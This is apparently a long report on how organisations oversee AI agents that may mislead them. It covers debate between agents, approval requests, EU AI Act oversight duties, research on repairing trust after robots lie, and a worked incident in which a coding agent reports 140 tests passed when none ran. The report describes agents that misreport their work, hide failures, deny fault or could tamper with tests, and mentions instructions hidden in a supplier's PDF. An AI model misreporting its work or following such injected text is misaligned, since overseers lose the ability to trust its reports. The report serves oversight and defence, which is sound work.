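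The COVID-19 study shows the effect of a single wrong advisor more clearly. When the advisor contradicted people who were initially right, only 49.3% of them were still right at the end. But the advisor was wrong in about half of the sessions by design, and few firms would use an agent that is wrong so often. Based on the published figures, people ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the advisor was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to a better advisor, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave them more accurate than the debates did. Opposed agents therefore make most sense for decisions where a rare deception would be very damaging, and less sense for everyday work with a good agent.

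Carro and colleagues also found two simple ways to get more accurate decisions from a debate. Combining the votes of several people who had read it raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, while having people discuss it afterwards added nothing. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone, so a firm could send the less certain decisions to another reviewer.

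Two agents can share a mistake, especially if they run on the same model or read the same altered file. One warning sign is that they argue about what a figure means but never about whether it is right. Another is that reviewers can't name the evidence that decided the matter. The bookkeeper will learn most from an opposing agent that points to particular invoices she can open.

### Practice on staged deceptions

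Staff could be trained by showing them planted false reports and then explaining what they missed, but the results of the closest experiment are not encouraging, though it used ordinary AI errors instead of deceptions. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did a debugging exercise in which they looked for mistakes in the AI's advice and explanations on eight other reviews, and learned after each one what they had missed.

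After the exercise, their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. They corrected fewer of their own wrong answers when the AI's advice was right (30%, down from 38%), and were no better at keeping right answers when it was wrong (61%, down from 64%). He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people underestimate it. This is plausible because the AI was wrong about half of the practice reviews, but participants had already underestimated it, and their estimates barely changed. The changes also did not differ significantly from those in a control group, which judged the same eight reviews without the exercise. Tiredness or a harder second set could explain the fall.

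The 2026 tournament suggests that people can improve through practice on the real task. Across rounds, the share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18%. When a team's two agents disagreed, the rate at which teams chose the right answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. But the tournament had no comparison group, and the question themes changed between rounds.

A firm that tries training staff with staged deceptions should include plenty of honest reports, and test staff before and after. If staff flag more honest reports as well as more false ones, the training may only have made them more suspicious, as the fake-news game often did.

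### Fewer but more serious approval requests

Many agents ask permission before they act, and people soon tire of answering. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking; the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 of the 105, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. All the reports describe problems, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to one.

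The rule for checking can help people decide which requests to drop. A request that takes a minute of someone's time at $30 an hour costs 50 cents. With p at 2% and d at 25%, it is worth making only if the action could lose more than $100. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The software then blocks some, allows the harmless ones and sends the rest to a person for approval. If the software wrongly classes a dangerous action as harmless, nobody sees a request, so someone should occasionally review a sample of the actions it allowed.

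Letting users write their own rules for an agent may protect them less than having them approve actions individually. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points fewer of the actions that overstepped the task than people who approved actions themselves. That result comes from the first 94 participants, only 16 of whom wrote rules, so the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. Approving actions individually was also risky, since people approved 40.3% of the overstepping actions they were asked about.

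The remaining requests also have to be informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most products still show only a one-line command, while plans and previews of changes give people much more to judge. Approving one plan also replaces many small requests, and users of Anthropic's coding agent reject plans far more often than commands. But a plan can't show everything the agent will later do, and several steps that look harmless can cause harm together. The interface in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore links each request to relevant earlier actions and shows their combined consequence.

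Timing matters too, because people in HAT-Lab noticed more when an alert interrupted them than when they saw a notice at the start. If staff approve nearly every request within a second or two, the firm is probably still asking for approval too often or showing them too little information.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

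These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and managing workers, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

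Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists employee monitoring, performance evaluation, promotion, task allocation and dismissal among the high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that only matches invoices probably would not. Organisations that use AI already have a lighter duty to help their staff understand it, whether or not the system is high-risk.

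Awareness of automation bias is a low standard for reviewers, because someone who can explain the bias can still approve a false report. A firm that wants to know whether its oversight works should also plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch.

### Whether people can be the main defence

The case against relying mainly on people is that they miss too much, even with help. With cognitive forcing, people still followed wrong advice nearly half the time. If one reviewer catches 25% of misleading reports, adding a second raises that to 44% at best, and probably less if both read the same misleading evidence. Mirsky and colleagues say that passing a decision to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. They also describe research on designing incentives so that honest reporting is in an agent's interest. This would reduce the need to catch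 lies afterwards, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about the agent's goals and information. Limiting what an agent can do is simpler. For example, an agent that can't change bank details can't redirect a payment that way, even if no one is checking its work.

Many of the worst results come from having people approve a stream of requests with little information, which they do badly. They do better when they have fewer decisions to make and some knowledge of their own. Trivia teams of players and agents were more accurate than either alone, and a student in the UK AI Security Institute's test exposed the agent by running the suspicious code himself. Somebody also has to decide what limits to set and which losses matter, and to notice when the limits are wrong.

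This reply is convincing for a few important decisions, but less so for routine approvals. The trivia players knew that their agents made mistakes, and those agents were not trying to deceive them. The bookkeeper's firm could sensibly let the agent match invoices and prepare payments, but give it no access to suppliers' bank details. When a supplier appears to have changed its account, she should phone the number already on file before updating anything.

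## Responding when a deception comes to light

Some misleading reports will get past any safeguards, and the firm will learn of them later from a supplier, an auditor or a crashed program. People then have to decide how far to trust the agent again, and their decision depends partly on whether they think it made a mistake or betrayed them.

### Incompetence or betrayal

Research on trust distinguishes competence violations, caused by inability or error, from integrity violations, caused by dishonesty. According to *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), the best way to repair trust after a competence violation is to show that you can find the problem and fix it. If a faulty comparison tool made the bookkeeper's agent skip eleven invoices, someone can replace the tool and she can see that the next batch is correct. If she thinks the agent hid that it had skipped them, a correct batch reassures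 her less, because a dishonest agent could also do good work when it had nothing to hide.

People seem to react more strongly to dishonesty than to low ability. Purdue University's *New Paper on Leaders' Trust in HAT Presented at CHI 2026* (2026) summarises an experiment by Chung and Yang in which a human leader directed one human and two AI agents in a block-moving task. Leaders trusted the agents less when the agents had low ability or low integrity, but integrity affected trust more. The leaders judged agents mainly on efficiency and obedience, so they may have been reacting partly to disobedience rather than dishonesty.

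A much smaller laboratory study, *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), also found that moral trust in a robot dropped after it violated people's trust (*p* = 0.003), while trust in its performance did not change significantly (*p* = 0.07). Technical problems left usable data from only 14 participants, too few to show that trust in its performance was unaffected.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* proposes that whether people feel betrayed may depend on how much agency they see in an AI, meaning its apparent capacity to think, plan and act for itself. If it seems to have a lot of agency, people treat trust as a matter between themselves and the AI, and a failure feels like a betrayal. If it seems to have little, they look to its designer instead. People see more agency in systems they can't predict or understand, and in those with a name, a gender and a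 voice. By this account, staff would tend to feel betrayed if a chatty agent called Sam falsely wrote "I've checked everything", but to blame the supplier if a script printed the same message.

This is a theoretical model, and people's answers fit it only loosely. Most of the ChatGPT users whom Zhan and colleagues interviewed thought it could not deceive on purpose, although it converses fluently. People's explanations also depend on what the machine did. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, 46 of the 166 people who read about the robot that complained of soreness attributed its behaviour to its programming or said that a robot can't deceive, compared with only 14 of the 169 who read about the robot that lied to Maria.

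Staff may mistake a polite agent that hides its failures for a clumsy one, or a badly designed tool for a deceptive one. The firm therefore shouldn't judge how serious the incident was by whether staff feel betrayed.

### The apology that worked best

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, studied apologies after a machine had lied. In a driving simulation, 341 people online and 20 in a laboratory took a dying friend to hospital. A robotic assistant warned that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the speed limit. When they arrived, they learned that there had been no police and asked the assistant why it had given false information.

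The assistant gave each participant one of five replies. In three of them it admitted the deception, with either a plain apology, an emotional apology, or an explanation that it had lied to stop an upset driver from speeding. In the fourth it only said it was sorry, and in the fifth it neither apologised nor admitted anything. None of the replies fully restored trust, but the apology without an admission restored the most. Among the replies that admitted the lie, the one with the explanation restored the most.

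The bare apology probably worked because it let drivers assume that a sensor had failed, which made an integrity violation look like a competence violation. The most effective repair was therefore also the one that left people with a false belief. It shouldn't have restored their trust in the assistant's warnings, because the assistant was as likely to lie as before. Drivers could at least learn from the explanation when to expect another lie, but those who understood it would trust the next police warning less. A firm that chose its agent's apologies by how much trust they recovered could end up using the least honest one.

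*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that a robot can restore more trust by apologising and accepting fault than by denying it, and that denial is sometimes worse than saying nothing. A denial can also add a falsehood to the original error. In a workplace experiment with 164 people, described by the University of Michigan, a robot picked up some wrong boxes on purpose, and one of its replies was "I picked the correct box so something else must have gone wrong". In an earlier experiment with 82 people, participants were more likely to retaliate against a robot when its offence looked like dishonesty and the robot denied it.

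### Why repairs wear out

Apologies lose their effect with repetition. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises after a robot's repeated mistakes. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports that none of the four fully restored the robot's trustworthiness after three violations, and calls this a "three strikes" limit. *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that the violations may have come too close together for trust to recover in between, so the limit may not apply to an agent that misleads someone once a year. The limit is consistent with the finding that people rely less on an agent they see make repeated errors.

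Esterwood and Robert have also suggested that some ways of repairing trust may work better on people who believe a robot can feel emotion, and others on people who believe it has intentions. Designers can easily encourage both beliefs. If the suggestion is right, an agent with a warm manner might regain more trust with the same apology without becoming any more reliable.

Promising to do better is the riskiest way to repair trust. *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) found that a robot that promised to do better and then failed lost significantly more trust than one that gave a general apology. An agent usually can't guarantee that it will keep such a promise, since the same model with the same tools may do the same thing again. It is safer for the firm to promise something it controls, such as having a person check every changed bank account.

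Evidence that an agent has really improved restores trust better than words do. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* describes research in which showing people that a robot had improved raised their trust above its starting level. Trusting the agent more can be sensible if the improvement removes the cause of the deception. But a faster or more accurate agent isn't necessarily more honest, so a new version could regain people's trust through its speed or accuracy while still being deceptive.

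The same paper cites studies in which agents gained trust by taking responsibility for errors, and in which people thought agents that corrected themselves were more capable than agents that made no errors. Rewarding confession is useful because coding agents rarely correct a false report unprompted. But an agent could earn that reward by admitting trivial errors while staying silent about serious ones. The bookkeeper should give credit for a confession only after checking that it covers the errors in the records.

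*From Apology to Action* (2026) records both whether language-model agents apologise and what they do next in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers set the outcome of the previous round, for instance that the agent betrayed a cooperative partner. In one version, an apologising agent can also accept a larger penalty to reduce its partner's. No people take part, so the experiment can't show what restores human trust, but the distinction between apology and later behaviour is useful at work. If an agent apologises for not running tests, whether it runs them next time is a separate observation.

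### Where distrust spreads

In Chung and Yang's teams, leaders' trust in the agents fell, but their trust in their human subordinate stayed stable. This offers some reassurance to people who work alongside a misleading agent, although the leaders gave people a baseline of trust from the start because they thought people were adaptable.

Much less is known about whether one agent's deception lowers trust in others. Some loss of trust in other agents would be justified. If the invoice agent misled the bookkeeper because of how its developer trained it, another agent built on the same model may do the same. If a fraudster hid instructions in a supplier's PDF, every agent that read the file is suspect, whichever company made it. If the cause was a mistake in one tool's success code, that is no reason to distrust an agent that never uses the tool. Staff can judge which other agents to distrust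 only if someone tells them the cause.

People can also come to distrust the organisation that uses the machine. Most people who read about the robot that secretly filmed guests also blamed the owner or manager of the property, while only 16 of the 161 named the programmer or creator. According to the paper's abstract, participants traced this deception to the designers, but the paper's own counts contradict that. An employer will probably be blamed too and can't count on people blaming the software company, although people blame the beneficiary of a deception slightly less when a machine carries it out.

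### The reputation of a firm with a deceptive chatbot

Four experiments from 2023 compared a firm that disclosed its chatbot with one that deliberately let customers believe the chatbot was human.

| Participants | What they judged | Hidden chatbot compared with disclosed chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 155 people | The firm, as customers might see it | Less ethical and less trustworthy |
| 178 full-time employees playing its staff | Whether they would leave | Odds of saying yes about ten times as high |
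| 104 full-time employees playing managers | A job candidate from the firm | Odds of hiring 85% lower; pay offer of 14 instead of 42 on a 100-point scale |
| 50 professional recruiters in China | A job candidate from the firm | Odds of hiring 73% lower; monthly pay offer of 5,300 yuan instead of 6,363 |

The first two experiments also included a firm about which participants learned nothing either way. People judging as customers trusted the deceptive firm about as much as this one, so disclosure seems to have raised trust more than deception lowered it. Employees, however, trusted the firm less when a manager told them to hide the chatbot than when the manager said nothing, perhaps because the instruction made them take part in the deception. They were also more inclined to think about quitting. On the yes-or-no question about leaving, the paper reports a clear difference between these two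 groups, but its test statistic (a chi-square of 3.43) is too small to support that.

The results about recruiters reflect more than guilt by association. Recruiters were told that employees at the deceptive firm misled customers into believing they were talking to a human, so a recruiter who marked the candidate down was judging the candidate's own likely conduct as well as the employer's. The third experiment also excluded 57 of its 161 participants for failing attention checks, most of them because they misreported whether the candidate's firm had disclosed its chatbot. Real recruiters would probably know far less about how a candidate's last employer ran its customer service, and would also have an interview and a CV to consider.

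All four experiments concern a policy that managers chose. An employer whose agent misled people against its wishes is less blameworthy, and its staff and recruiters might judge it more kindly. They probably would not if the employer learned of the deception and hid it, since it would then have chosen to deceive too.

### Why staff may keep quiet

A firm can respond to a deception only if somebody reports it, and the person who was using the agent is usually best placed to do so. Reporting it may mean admitting to a supervisor that an AI did part of the work.

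Admitting to AI use can make people trust a worker less. People Matters' *Employees who use ChatGPT may be trusted less by managers* describes five experiments with money at stake and a field study by Meyers, Bigman and Briker, published in *The Leadership Quarterly*. In one experiment, participants supervised workers hired to write social media posts, and learned whether each worker had used AI. They could accept a worker's account of the hours spent or ask for verification. They accepted it 68% of the time when the worker had written the posts without AI and 24% of the time when the worker had used it.

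The 24% measures trust in a timesheet. A worker who used AI might have finished in minutes and so had more room to exaggerate the hours, which makes checking sensible even for a supervisor with nothing against AI. This explains the gap better than it explains the results elsewhere. In the field study, the more widely graduate students used language models, the less their academic supervisors trusted them. Students who were trusted less also received worse ratings of performance and promotion prospects, although these are associations and the causation could partly run the other way.

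HealthDay (2026) reports that the penalty was about the same with no AI policy as with a ban, and that encouraging AI use reduced it substantially but did not eliminate it. But People Matters says the penalty was no longer statistically significant when AI use was encouraged. Both can be true, because a smaller penalty can remain in the data and still be compatible with chance. Neither the importance of the task nor the supervisor's own experience with AI consistently reduced the penalty.

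The researchers warn that employees may go on using AI without saying so. Other research suggests employees have a reason to hide it. In all 13 experiments described in the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, which involved more than 5,000 people, those who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less.

The trust penalty may discourage staff from reporting an agent's misconduct, although none of these experiments measured this. Suppose an analyst finds that an agent invented two figures in a report she has already submitted. Reporting this would reveal that she used an agent and didn't check its work, so the trust penalty gives her a reason to correct the figures quietly instead. Her supervisor may never know, and the firm would lose its chance to warn everyone else who uses the same agent. The effect should be weaker where the firm assigned the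 agent and everybody knows she uses it, although she would still have to admit that she accepted a false report.

A firm could reduce this pressure by stating in writing which uses of AI it encourages, and by letting staff report an agent's false statements to someone who doesn't evaluate their work. It should also expect more reports at first, and shouldn't treat the increase as proof that its agents have become worse.

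### An agent that reported tests it never ran

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm uses a coding agent to maintain the program that imports invoices. On Friday the agent changes how the program handles credit notes and reports that all 140 tests passed. The firm's developer puts the new version into use. On Tuesday the bookkeeper notices that the program has recorded two credit notes as bills. The developer looks at the test server, which keeps its own records, and finds that no tests ran on Friday.

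The developer should preserve the record before asking the agent anything. She suspends its access and copies the conversation, its instructions, the files it read, its command log and the server's records to a place the agent can't reach. She also notes the model version. Questioning the agent would start it working again, and it might then run the tests and leave a record that makes Friday's report look premature rather than false. Its explanation would also come from the same source as the report in doubt, so she needs the record to check it. If the agent apologises and says it confused two projects, she can look for the second project in the log.

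The log may narrow down the cause. A test command that crashed but returned a success code suggests a fault in the tool. An instruction to skip the tests, hidden in a file from outside, suggests a compromised agent, and the developer should then check everything else that read the file. Suppose the log shows no attempt to run the tests and no such instruction. The developer can't tell whether the agent lost track of its work or had learned to claim success, so she shouldn't call the incident a glitch when she describes it to others. She doesn't need to settle the question before she acts.

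The developer first tells the bookkeeper, who may be about to pay suppliers from the wrong figures. A useful message might read: "Friday's import program went live untested. It has recorded at least two credit notes as bills. Please hold payments to any supplier with a credit note since Friday." This tells the bookkeeper what was false and what to do, without passing on the agent's apology or promise that this will never happen again. If the firm has already overpaid a supplier, a person should contact that supplier. Other teams that use the same agent also need to know what happened and what the developer hasn't yet worked out.

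The developer next checks the agent's earlier work. The agent reported passing tests 80 times in the past quarter, and comparing those reports with the server's records takes an hour. Six of the reports have no matching test run. The developer runs the tests for the parts of the program affected by the changes in those six reports and finds one more fault, in the handling of foreign currency. The bookkeeper then has to recheck the foreign invoices from that period, because correcting the program doesn't correct the entries it has already made.

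Other claims, such as "I checked that no other program uses this file", describe actions that leave no trace on the server. The developer picks 30 of these claims at random and investigates each one. Even if all 30 are true, up to about 10% of such claims could still be false, so she should also investigate every claim that could lead to serious damage if it were false.

The firm can then reset what the agent may do alone. The agent may still write code and propose changes, but the software blocks each change from going into use unless the test server itself has recorded a pass. This is better than asking the agent to be more careful, because the decision no longer depends on what the agent reports. The firm can even give the agent back some freedom before anyone trusts it again. But the new rule would protect very little if the agent could edit the tests or the server's records.

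For claims that the server can't confirm, the developer checks a random sample and loosens the checks only after a set number of true reports in a row. Sixty would suggest that fewer than about 5% are false, if the agent can't tell which ones she will check. She restarts the count for a new model version or a new kind of task.

Finally, the firm measures reliance again by looking at what staff do, since what they say in a survey would reveal little about that. Suppose developers opened the test record for 10% of the agent's reports before the incident, 90% in the week after it and 15% two months later. Their caution has faded, and the firm now depends almost entirely on the server's rule. The firm can plant a few false reports among honest ones to see how many the developers catch. How they treat the honest reports matters as much, because a developer who reruns by hand every test the server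 has already confirmed is relying on the agent too little. The firm should also check whether people have stopped using other agents. If the accounts team has gone back to typing in delivery notes because of a fault in credit notes, somebody needs to explain to them what went wrong.
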